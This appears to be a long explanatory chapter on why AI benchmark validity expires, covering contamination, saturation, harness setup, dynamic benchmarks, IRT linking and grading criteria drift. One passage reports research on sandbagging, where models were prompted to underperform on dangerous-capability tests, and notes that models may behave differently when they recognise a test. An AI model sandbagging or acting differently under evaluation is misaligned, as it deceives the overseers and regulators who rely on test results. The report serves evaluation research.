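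Researchers can also save time by measuring an earlier outcome, such as whether a maintainer accepts a patch, instead of waiting for a release. But they need evidence that the earlier outcome predicts the later one. Commits, for instance, would have been a poor substitute for releases. Slow studies are still useful after their numbers go out of date, because they can reveal a problem to look for. If a trial finds that people leave out important symptoms, for example, developers can quickly test whether a new model asks about them.

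## Why a valid test can become invalid over time

Evidence that a test measures what it should can go out of date, just as a study's figures can. A driver who has memorised an optician's chart can recite the bottom line with poor eyesight. The chart hasn't changed and still works for other people, but this driver's result no longer depends on how well they see. The same thing can happen to benchmarks, and the general argument has four steps:

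1. Evidence of validity supports a particular use of the scores, for a particular population of models.
2. The models change, and so do the ways people use them.
3. Developers add to these changes when they optimise their models for the test.
4. Evidence of validity therefore expires, and somebody has to renew it.

### How far the argument holds

The first step follows from Messick's account, which ties validity to how people use scores. It also fits Borsboom's account, because whether an attribute causes differences in the results can depend on who takes the test, as with the driver who has memorised the chart. In Sühr and colleagues' terms, the test has to work the same way for new models as for old ones.

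Models and their uses change, but only some changes make a test invalid. If a new model solves seating puzzles by combining the clues, as the old one did, the old evidence for the test's validity still applies. It no longer applies if the new model recognises the puzzles instead.

The claim about developers is harder to establish. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how hard it had become to tell the best models apart on 60 benchmarks. After allowing for age, they found no clear relation between this difficulty and how often a benchmark appeared in companies' reports (correlation 0.05, $p = 0.73$). A relation would be expected if optimisation were the main cause. However, most of the benchmarks were already widely used, so there were few little-used ones for comparison. The conclusion doesn't depend on the claim about developers, because test items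 can get into training data by accident.

The best evidence against the conclusion comes from Desai and colleagues, whose main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. Of the nine results they rechecked, eight held in both groups. The ninth pointed the same way in both but was no longer statistically clear with half as many models. So researchers don't need to discard everything they know about a benchmark whenever a new model comes out.

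But most of these findings are about faults, such as capability benchmarks that don't separate one capability from another, and a lasting fault doesn't show that a test stays valid. The comparison also left out the saturated benchmarks, which are among the tests most likely to have become invalid. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their data may be a snapshot in time. Their results count against the claim that evidence of validity expires with every new model, but are consistent with the weaker claim that it expires when something changes how models get their scores or what people want to learn from those scores.

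### Contamination

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. In February 2026 it announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI audited the benchmark to find out whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. The audit found the overly strict tests described earlier. It also found contamination, since the tasks and their solutions come from public software projects that many companies use for training.

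To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the solution, so another model checked the strongest examples to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers where it belonged, which is hard to explain except by memory. GPT-5.2 reproduced a two-line fix, but this is weaker evidence because its hint revealed part of the answer.

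A simple calculation shows how contamination can change a ranking. If a model can solve a share $p$ of the tasks by itself, and remembers the answers to a share $c$ regardless of their difficulty, its score is

$$s = p + c(1 - p)$$

A model with $p = 0.60$ and $c = 0.20$ scores 68%, which is higher than the score of a model that can solve 65% of the tasks and has memorized none.

Memory is especially useful in SWE-bench Verified because some tests require details that the task description omits. One task required a setting called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a setting with that name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the whole rise from 74.9% to 80.9%. Exposure to the answers could account for a gain of this size, although some of the successes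 may have been good guesses and earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

The benchmark's items did not change, but its strict tests made it a worse measure of the best models as those models improved. A model that scores 40% fails 300 of the 500 tasks, so the roughly 82 flawed tasks can account for at most 27% of its failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 96 tasks, and the flawed ones could account for up to 85% of those failures.

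Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch had earlier estimated its error rate at 5–10%, well below what OpenAI's audit implies. Epoch also guards against a different kind of leak, in which a model looks up the answer during the test, by blocking network access and deleting the part of each project's history that contains the human fix.

Test items with known dates can give clearer evidence of contamination. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 check of GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. GPT-4 regularly solved problems labelled easy that were added before 5 September 2021, but it solved none of the later ones. Even if the later problems were somewhat harder, that alone probably wouldn't explain such a sudden drop. Developers often don't report how much a model's training data overlaps with test data. A study cited by Eriksson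 and colleagues found such reports for only 9 of 30 models.

### Saturation

A benchmark can stop separating the best models even if none of them has seen the items. Akhtar and colleagues measure this with an index based on the gap between the best score, $s_1$, and the fifth best, $s_5$:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}$$

$SE$ is the uncertainty in the gap. If the five models score almost the same, $R$ is near 0 and $S$ is near 1. Suppose a benchmark has 900 items, and the best and fifth-best models score 95% and 92%. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items, so 900 items count as 30. $SE$ is then 6.4 points and $S$ is 0.80, which they class as high.

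Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. This included 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, though the difference could be due to chance.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on the square root. If the example counted all 900 items, $S$ would fall from 0.80 to 0.001. Akhtar and colleagues found that counting every item kept the benchmarks in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band out of five. So the index is more useful for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated. It can also be high when the best models all get the same low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. A better kind of model might still score higher than the others on such a benchmark, whereas scores near 100% leave little room for improvement.

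They also found no difference in saturation between public benchmarks and those with private test items. The sample had only four private benchmarks, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help. But there is good reason to expect that secrecy won't prevent saturation, because models may become able to solve the items without having seen them.

Once a benchmark is saturated, its scores can no longer rank models, but they can strengthen the claim that a model has mastered the task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model saturates FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, with a score of 98%. If the benchmark is valid, this is excellent evidence that the model can solve such problems, but poor evidence that it is better than a rival with 97%. Contamination makes scores weaker evidence both of mastery and of which model is better.

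### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the setup

ARC-AGI-3 went from almost impossible to saturated within a year, but only in one of its two setups. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar games on a grid, and the model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%.

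In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced part of the difficulty to the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and kept only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

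ARC Prize now reports results both ways. The table gives the official scores. The 70.3% figure comes from ARC Prize, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the 100% figure.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
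| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Anyone who compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% would credit the newer model with 37 points that came from the setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to OpenAI's use of the higher figure, but its title overstates the harness's effect, because the score rose by 55 points between the two models in the standard setup.

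Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on the test setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard setup, they range from 17.5% to 62.7%, so the benchmark still separates better performances from worse ones. In the adapted setup, they all fall between 96.7% and 99.9%, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

Which setup is more valid depends on the claim. ARC Prize keeps the standard setup so that every company's models face the same conditions, and expects a truly general AI to cope with them. OpenAI argues that the adapted setup is closer to how people use its models. They disagree partly about the construct, since the standard setup requires a model to decide what to write down for later, which could be seen as part of learning an unfamiliar game or as an irrelevant demand. Identical conditions also may not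 be equally fair, because some developers train their models to rely on reasoning that the standard setup discards.

As with ARC-AGI-3, scores on SWE-bench Verified depend on the setup. When Epoch AI upgraded its software and raised its limits for the benchmark in February 2026, models' scores improved significantly. It then retested the main models so that it could compare results from the same setup. Evidence that a test is valid therefore applies to a particular model and setup together, and changing the setup can make that evidence out of date even if the model stays the same.

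The 99.9% result is good evidence of fast learning in small, predictable games, at least when the model can keep its reasoning. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and ARC Prize doesn't treat the result as proof of general intelligence.

### Optimisation for the test

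A test that developers target starts to lose validity when some ways of raising the score don't improve the construct and developers find those ways easier. Eriksson and colleagues quote Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is too strong as a general rule, since a student who prepares for a driving test usually becomes a better driver.

Suppose a model's score is the sum of its reasoning ability and its skill at this particular test, and the two are unrelated. At first, the standard deviation across models is 10 points for ability and 3 for test skill. Ability then accounts for $10^2/(10^2 + 3^2)$, or 92%, of the variation in scores. Later, the models are closer in reasoning ability and developers compete mainly on test skill, so the standard deviations are 5 and 8. Ability now accounts for only $5^2/(5^2 + 8^2)$, or 28%. A validation study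 of the first group of models would be seriously misleading about the second, even if every model reasoned better than before.

Entries in the ARC Prize contests are good examples of systems built for a particular test. Faisal reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in one year. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that used an openly available model and scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3. For the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, several agents write and test programs separately, and another revises their answers. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, each agent tries short series of moves and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out.

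Frieder didn't train the system on the test games, so contamination isn't the obvious explanation for its scores. Testing guesses and recording the results is also a sensible way to learn any game. But Frieder attributes the scores to many design choices working together, and made those choices for this contest. The results show what the whole system can do on ARC tasks, but not whether the underlying model would learn as well in a different system, or whether this system would do well at other tasks. Researchers could test the system on other tasks by giving it unfamiliar ones in another format, without letting its developers adapt it first.

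Optimisation can also lower scores. A developer that wants to avoid regulation might want its model to underperform on tests deliberately, which Eriksson and colleagues call sandbagging. In a 2024 study they describe, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the models kept up their performance on tests of harmless ones. Models also increasingly show signs of recognising tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its results are a weaker guide to what it will do in ordinary use.

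### Changes in what people use models for

A test can also become invalid because people want to know something else. A company that used to ask a model for small repairs and now asks for whole features needs different evidence, even if it keeps the same model. The human fixes in METR's sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks changed about 17 lines of code on average, while the average in an earlier METR study was over 500. Even a clean score on the short tasks would be limited evidence about the long ones, because a model has more opportunities to break something or misunderstand the project in a long task.

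A test is most likely to become outdated without anyone noticing when people start using models for different tasks, because the scores still look normal. Companies' announcements are one place to look for this change. OpenAI now advertises GPT-6 Astra for filling in tax forms, updating customer records and testing software, and reports an average of about 40 minutes per task on a benchmark of computer use. Many benchmarks still ask for a single answer. They can remain valid for the uses their makers intended while covering less and less of what people do with models.

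### New items, new criteria or a new construct

The remedy for contamination is to use new items of the same kind. OpenAI recommends replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, because it found fewer and milder signs of contamination in Pro and no model could reproduce a complete fix. In dynamic benchmarks, the makers routinely replace or add items. New items help less against optimisation if they allow the same shortcut. For example, a model that has learned to answer "not enough information" on BBQ would also do well on new passages that lack the information.

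New items don't correct a bad scoring rule either. If the tests for new coding tasks also require function names that the task descriptions don't mention, correct solutions will still fail. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade each answer as a whole. This deals with both problems, but OpenAI acknowledges that it takes a lot of resources.

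A saturated benchmark may need harder items. If the best models still score well below the ceiling but the differences between them are too small to distinguish from noise, it may just need more items. If models really have mastered the task, the benchmark's makers can retire it. Akhtar and colleagues recommend setting the conditions for revision or retirement when designing a benchmark. That also makes it harder for developers to claim that a test is no longer useful only after a rival has beaten them on it.

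When people's questions about models change, a benchmark needs to measure a new construct. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two ARC benchmarks as tests of passive fluid intelligence and the third as a test of adapting to new interactive environments. A model's scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 therefore don't track progress on the same ability, even though the benchmarks share a name.

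Researchers can first test the same models on new items of similar difficulty to decide which remedy a benchmark needs. A large drop in scores suggests that the models had seen the old items or learned a shortcut that doesn't work on the new ones. If scores stay about the same but no longer predict how models perform in use, the problem is more likely to be in the grading or the construct, and adding more items of the same kind won't help.

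## Replacing test questions while keeping scores comparable

Replacing test questions can stop models from scoring well with memorised answers, but it makes scores harder to compare over time. If last year's best model solved 70% of one set of seating puzzles and this year's solves 70% of a new set, the two models may be equally good, or the newer one may be better and its puzzles harder. To compare the scores, evaluators need to measure how hard the new puzzles are relative to the old ones.

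The methods for producing new items correct different faults. Developers can have people try to write items that current models get wrong, draw items from recently published material, or follow a plan that sets how many items of each kind the benchmark should have.

### Items that defeat current models

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a website where people try to write items that a current model gets wrong. In one task, the writer reads a passage and enters a sentence that either follows from it or doesn't. The model answers immediately, and if its answer differs from the writer's, other people check that the writer was right. Researchers can then train a stronger model on the collected items, and the writers try to fool that one.

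Replacing test questions mainly fixes saturation, but it can also expose shortcuts. On one task, models of the time scored over 90% on two standard tests but no more than 50% on questions that people had written to make strong models fail. In one project, such questions cost about $1 each to write and check, compared with 50 to 64 cents for ordinary ones.

The failure rates don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the writers were looking for failures. The rates are also unfair to the model the writers were trying to defeat. Suppose two models each fail 10% of ordinary items, and their failures are unrelated. If the writers keep only items the first model fails, the first model scores 0% on the resulting test and the second scores 90%. Kiela and colleagues suggest using several different models as targets, though they accept that this can't account for future models.

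### Items from recent material

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark built from recent competition problems, news articles, film plots and research abstracts. In one task, a program adds spelling mistakes to an abstract, and the model has to correct them without changing anything else. Each monthly update replaces about a sixth of the items, and the organisers keep new items private for a month.

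This mainly addresses contamination, but doesn't fully prevent it. About five-sixths of the items are public at any time, so a new model may have trained on many of them. Some of the maths items are reworded contest problems, and the originals are often online with their solutions.

The updates also prevent people from comparing scores across versions of the benchmark. White and colleagues replace the oldest and easiest tasks first and aim for tasks on which the top models succeed 30–70% of the time, so the benchmark gets harder as models improve, and its scores can't show long-term progress. If an update replaces a sixth of the questions, and a model solved 90% of the removed questions but solves 40% of their replacements, its score falls by $50/6$, or 8.3 points, although the model hasn't changed. To keep the leaderboard fair, White and colleagues retest 40 to 50 models on about 200 questions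 each month, so people can compare models on the same version.

### Items generated to a plan

*BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker vivo, describes a benchmark of 150 tasks for models that operate phone apps. The designers first set quotas, such as how many tasks should take more than ten steps, use the result of one subtask in the next, or require the model to stop and ask the user. A language model drafts tasks to fill the quotas, and experts correct the drafts. When scores get too high, the designers plan to change the quotas and generate a new set of tasks.

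Quotas mainly repair uneven coverage, but they also make it clear how two versions of a benchmark differ. Suppose a model completes 90% of tasks with independent parts and 60% of tasks in which one part depends on another. It scores 84% if the benchmark mixes the two kinds 80 to 20, and 75% if it mixes them 50 to 50. Anyone who knows both quotas can reweight the second result to the first mix and get 84% again. This works only if the new tasks of each kind are as hard as the old ones, which quotas alone can't guarantee.

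Changing the quotas can also change what the test measures. Nearly 40% of vivo's tasks test whether the model consults the user at the right moment, and vivo chose this emphasis partly by studying where its own models failed. Its new model then scored highest, at 87.4%, compared with 82.3% for the best commercial rival. With 150 tasks, the standard error of that gap is about 4 points if the two results are independent, so the lead could be due to chance.

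On AndroidWorld, a benchmark developed outside vivo, vivo's model scored 84.9% and Qwen3.8-Max scored 85.3%. On vivo's own benchmark, Qwen3.8-Max scored 64.2%. Vivo's benchmark may test something important that AndroidWorld leaves out, or vivo may have trained its model for the kinds of task in its own benchmark. Both are probably partly true.

### What repeated rounds can achieve

Dynabench's approach assumes that collecting failures round after round will keep producing better models. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, tested that assumption mathematically. Their simplified process has four steps:

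1. Developers train a model on the current data, and it gets at most a share $\varepsilon$ of that data wrong.
2. People find the cases in the whole population that the model gets wrong.
3. The organisers mix these failures with the original data and the failures from earlier rounds, in equal parts.
4. Developers train a new model on the mix, and the process repeats. At the end, the models from all the rounds vote on each answer.

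Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and the original data represent the whole population. The first model fails on 5% of cases, and those failures make up half of the next round's data. The second model fails on at most 5% of this data, so it fails on at most 10% of the first model's failures. Both models therefore fail on at most 10% of 5%, or 0.5%, of the population, which is $2\varepsilon^2$.

A vote among three models is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong, so after three rounds the error is of order $\varepsilon^2$. If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, this is 0.25% ignoring constants, but adding the upper bounds for the three possible pairs of models gives $11\varepsilon^2$, or 2.75%.

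More rounds may not reduce the error. Each round adds another part to the mix, so every part gets a smaller share. Once there are 20 parts, each makes up 5% of the data, and a model could get one of them entirely wrong and still meet the 5% target. It might also repeat mistakes that an earlier model avoided. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds and any weights, there are cases in which the error stays at or above $\varepsilon^2/8$.

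A two-level design reduces the error further. The organisers run the three-round process three times, each time adding the combined errors of the earlier runs to the starting data, and then take a vote among the three results. The error is of order $\varepsilon^3$, or 0.0125% if we ignore constants. In a population of a million cases, that is 125 errors, compared with 2,500 for one run and 50,000 for a single model. But people have to search for failures up to nine times, and Shirali and colleagues doubt that deeper designs would be practical.

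The proof shows that bad cases exist, but not how common they are. To see what happens in practice, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on CIFAR-10 and on a set of sentence pairs. They used only items that a model had already classified correctly, so zero error was possible. The error still levelled off above zero on both datasets.

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports a more encouraging experiment with human writers. Over 20 rounds, people wrote sentences about ten short passages. Some tried to fool a model that the researchers updated after every round, while others wrote ordinary sentences without a model. On a separate expert-written test that wasn't designed to fool any model, training on the ordinary sentences produced the more accurate model for the first four rounds. By round 20, the model trained on the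 adversarial sentences made 26% fewer errors than the other. This is consistent with the theorem, under which later rounds can help but aren't guaranteed to.

The theorem concerns models trained on the collected data. If a benchmark is used only to test models, there is no reason to expect errors to fall from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon^2$. But a collection of failures still becomes less and less like the population it came from, so the latest round is a poor test by itself. Kiela and colleagues recommend testing models on all the rounds and on good fixed test sets, much as programmers keep their old software tests when they write new ones.

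### Wrong labels among the failures

A result about labels, the answers that the test counts as correct, also carries over. A model can appear to fail an item because its label is wrong, so a search for failures will also collect mislabelled items. Shirali and colleagues prove that if the share of randomly labelled cases is larger than $\varepsilon$, those cases can become a substantial part of the data.

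Suppose each item has two possible answers, a share $m$ of the items have the wrong label, and the model really gets a share $e$ of items wrong, whether or not the label is right. The model appears to fail when it is right and the label is wrong, or when it is wrong and the label is right. The share of apparent failures that are really bad labels is

$$\frac{m(1-e)}{m(1-e) + (1-m)e}$$

If 2% of items have the wrong label and the model's true error rate is 5%, the share of answers marked wrong that were actually correct is $0.019/0.068$, or about 28%. If the true error rate is 1%, the share is $0.0198/0.0296$, or about 67%. It rises because a better model makes fewer real mistakes while the rate of bad labels stays the same. The flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified could likewise account for a larger share of failures as models improved.

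Checking the labels can greatly reduce the share that are wrong. If reviewers catch 90% of the bad labels and keep all the real failures, that share falls from 67% to 17% at a 1% error rate. Wallace and colleagues kept a sentence only if three people agreed on its label or, after a disagreement, if four out of five did. They discarded 37% of the sentences aimed at the updated model and 30% of the ordinary ones. Strict checking can also remove difficult items whose labels are correct, since people are more likely to disagree about those.

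### Linking two versions through anchor items

Anchor items are the same in both versions of a test, so researchers can use them to relate the two scales. In an invented example, researchers fit the item response formula to each version separately, setting the average model's ability to 0 each time. Better models took the second version, so the four anchors look easier there.

| Anchor | Difficulty on the first scale | Difficulty on the second scale | Shift |
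|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −1.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.0 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| D | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The average shift is 0.8. The anchors haven't changed, so the second group of models is probably better by 0.8. Adding 0.8 to every ability and difficulty on the second scale puts both versions on the first scale. A new model with an ability of 0.3 on the second scale has an ability of 1.1 on the first, so it should have a 75% chance of solving an old item of difficulty 0, even if it has never been tested on that item.

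A single shift is enough only if a unit is the same size on both scales. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) therefore estimates a stretch as well as a shift, after removing any anchor whose estimates haven't stabilized.

Stretching can matter for real AI benchmarks. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the results of seven models on two versions of METR's test. A model with twice another's horizon on the old version had about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one (95% interval 2.0 to 2.6). The ratio would have stayed at two under a simple shift, which multiplies every horizon by the same number. Seven models are too few to estimate the relation precisely, and Costa estimates that it would take about 31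 to reliably detect a 10% departure from a simple shift.

### When anchors leak

Anchors have to stay in use for a long time, which gives them more chances to leak into training data. Suppose anchor D leaks, and its difficulty on the second scale comes out as −1.6 instead of 0.4. Its shift is then 2.8, which raises the average shift from 0.8 to 1.3. Every model that took the second version appears 0.5 better than it is, including models that have never seen the leaked item. The new model's predicted chance of answering the old item correctly rises from 75% to 83%.

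One bad anchor is fairly easy to handle. The median shift in this example is 0.85, so using the median instead of the average removes most of the error. Researchers can also test whether one item's difficulty has shifted more than that of the other items. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) does this for translated benchmarks, using the most stable quarter of the items as anchors and testing each remaining item against them. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looks for items that behave differently for one family of models. This check could reveal a leak to a single developer.

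These checks fail if all the anchors leak to a similar extent. If every anchor looks 0.5 easier than it should, the shifts still match, so the checks can't distinguish the leak from progress.

Old models can provide an independent check on whether the anchors have leaked. Researchers can keep copies of some open-weight models, which anyone can download, and run them on the new items. These models can't have learned items written after their training ended. Researchers already know the models' abilities on the old scale, so the models' answers show how hard the new items are without using the anchors. If newer models then seem much better on the anchors than on the new items, a leak is a likely explanation.

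Costa recommends choosing such models from different families and from across the old range of scores. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) also uses models to link separately analysed parts of a large benchmark. Linking this way is much easier with models than with people, who can rarely answer every item.

But the old models have to solve some of the new questions, because if they fail them all, their scores provide little information about how hard the questions are. The old models may also fail questions about recent news because they don't know the facts, which would make those questions look harder than they are for newer models.

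It therefore seems sensible to use both old models and anchors, keep the anchors private, and retire a few at each revision. Private anchors can still leak, since testing a commercial model usually means sending the items to its developer's computers. Retiring anchors also makes comparisons across many versions less precise, because they then depend on a chain of links, each with its own error. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.1, a chain of nine has a standard error of 0.3.

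### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks with no items in common can still share a scale if enough models have taken more than one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 38 benchmarks on one scale this way. It used 1,324 scores from 179 models, which covered only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method resembles item response theory, but it treats each whole benchmark as a single item, with its own difficulty and a slope that determines how quickly scores rise with capability.

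Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which now covers 41 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index can compare models whose capabilities are too far apart for any one benchmark to measure both. For example, an old model might score 0% on a hard test and 70% on an easy one, while a new model scores 60% and 100%. Results from models in between put the two tests on the same scale.

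Percentage points on different benchmarks aren't interchangeable, because the benchmarks have different slopes. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, but when a model's capability rises from 145 to 150, its expected score goes from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

But the index relies on the assumption that one number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge isn't strictly true. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests the use of images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The assumption is even less accurate when people are included. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people do almost perfectly on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI and little better than chance on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, whereas many models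 do the opposite. A single number therefore can't rank people and models correctly on both.

Joining benchmarks into one index keeps the scores comparable, but what the index measures can still change. If developers switch from knowledge tests to coding tests, the index will increasingly reflect coding. The difficulty of a very hard new benchmark also cannot be estimated well when most models score near zero, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates it.

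### Choosing items for each model

Once items are on one scale, different models can take different items and still get comparable scores. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, a project led from Ai2, used this to build an adaptive test. The program estimates a model's ability from its answers so far, gives it the most informative remaining item, and updates the estimate. The information from an item is

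$$I = a^2 P(1-P)$$

where $P$ is the model's chance of answering correctly and $a$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. If $a = 1$, an item with a 50% chance of success gives 0.25 units of information and one with a 95% chance gives 0.0475, so one well-matched item is worth about five easy ones. Doubling $a$ makes an item four times as informative at the same $P$.

Hofmann and colleagues estimated the items' properties from 102 models, then tested six others at many points during their training. They checked how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same capability, which is a form of convergent validity. With 10 items, the average error was 10.1 places for the adaptive test and 20.0 for accuracy on random items. With 500 items, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1, so adaptive testing helps most when the test must be short.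 *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* has since applied the method to safety benchmarks.

The adaptive test also avoids most mislabelled items. A random selection of 100 items from MMLU contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, and an adaptive selection contained 0.01. Searching for items that models fail turns up mislabelled ones, because even good models fail them. The adaptive test instead selects items that stronger models pass and weaker ones fail, and mislabelled items rarely fit that pattern. But this selection rule could also exclude a good item that tests a skill unrelated to the rest of the benchmark, so a more efficient test might cover less of the construct.

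Adaptive tests could also be more vulnerable to leaks. In Hofmann and colleagues' version, the first item is always the same, and the most informative items are likely to come up often. If a model had learned those few items, its score could rise more than if it had learned the same number of items from a test that picks them at random.

The difficulty estimates also need regular updating. If none of the original models solved an item, their results don't show whether it is slightly or far too hard for them. Such items all get the same estimated difficulty, so once a much better model reaches them, the test can no longer measure it precisely. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) proposes generating new items near the limit of such a model's ability and placing them on the existing scale. Estimating their difficulty still requires models that solve some of them and fail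 others, and at first there may be only one such model. The scale is therefore likely to be least certain for the newest and strongest models.

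## Revising the grading criteria as people see more answers

New questions on a well-calibrated scale don't help if the grading is wrong. An exact-match rule can grade an answer like "72", but not a summary of a contract or advice about breakfast. For these, evaluators write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "names both parties" or "mentions the sugar content", and a person or an LLM judge grades each answer against it. People who try to finish the rubric before they start grading often find that they can't.

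Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this problem criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. People need criteria to grade answers, but they change those criteria as they grade. Teachers do something similar when they update a marking scheme after finding the same unexpected mistake in several students' work.

### EvalGen and its first users

Shankar and colleagues observed criteria drift while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a model's answers. It works in five steps:

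1. GPT-4 reads the prompt the developer wants to test and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to.
2. GPT-4 writes one or more candidate checks for each criterion. A check is either a short program, which suits word limits, or an instruction to an LLM judge, which suits tone.
3. While the candidates run, the developer marks a sample of answers as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the developer's marks.
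5. A report card shows how closely the chosen checks match the marks.

EvalGen treats a good answer as one that meets every criterion, so it lowers the ranking of any check that fails an answer the user graded as good. This makes grading quick, but a bad grade doesn't show which criterion the answer failed. Four of the first nine users asked to grade each criterion separately.

Those nine users were practitioners who had built products with language models. They had up to 40 minutes to put together checks for a simple task, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo picked out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets and described each one in a sentence.

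Five of the nine people wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them at first rejected any answer that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they accepted those in which most of the entities were proper nouns. One of these two also twice marked answers as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks.

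People also meant different things by the same criterion. All nine participants had a rule against hashtags. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave out Nike altogether, while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them a program that looked for the "#" character, which suited only the second. More grading wouldn't have helped the first, because all the candidate checks used the same reading of the rule.

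The participants rated, from 1 to 7, how well the final checks matched their grades. The ratings ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4.

The study is good evidence that criteria drift happens, but it can't show how common the drift is. The participants were the first nine suitable people to answer a Twitter post, and all were experienced developers. Only three went back to revise their criteria, so it is unclear whether the criteria would have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt they would, because people were adapting their criteria to the answers in front of them, and a new model or prompt would produce different answers.

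### Comparing a check with a person's grades

Two numbers describe how well a check matches a person's grades. Coverage, $C$, is the share of bad answers that the check fails. The false failure rate, $F$, is the share of good answers that it fails. Shankar and colleagues combine them in a single alignment score, which is low if either number is poor:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{2C(1-F)}{C + (1-F)}$$

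Suppose a developer grades 40 answers and marks 10 as bad. A check fails 8 of the bad answers and 3 of the good ones. The developer then sees more answers, becomes stricter, and changes 5 of the 40 marks from good to bad, all for answers the check had passed.

| | First grades | Revised grades |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 10 | 15 |
| Good answers | 30 | 25 |
| Bad answers the check fails | 8 | 8 |
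| Good answers the check fails | 3 | 3 |
| Coverage | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| False failure rate | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Alignment | 0.85 | 0.66 |

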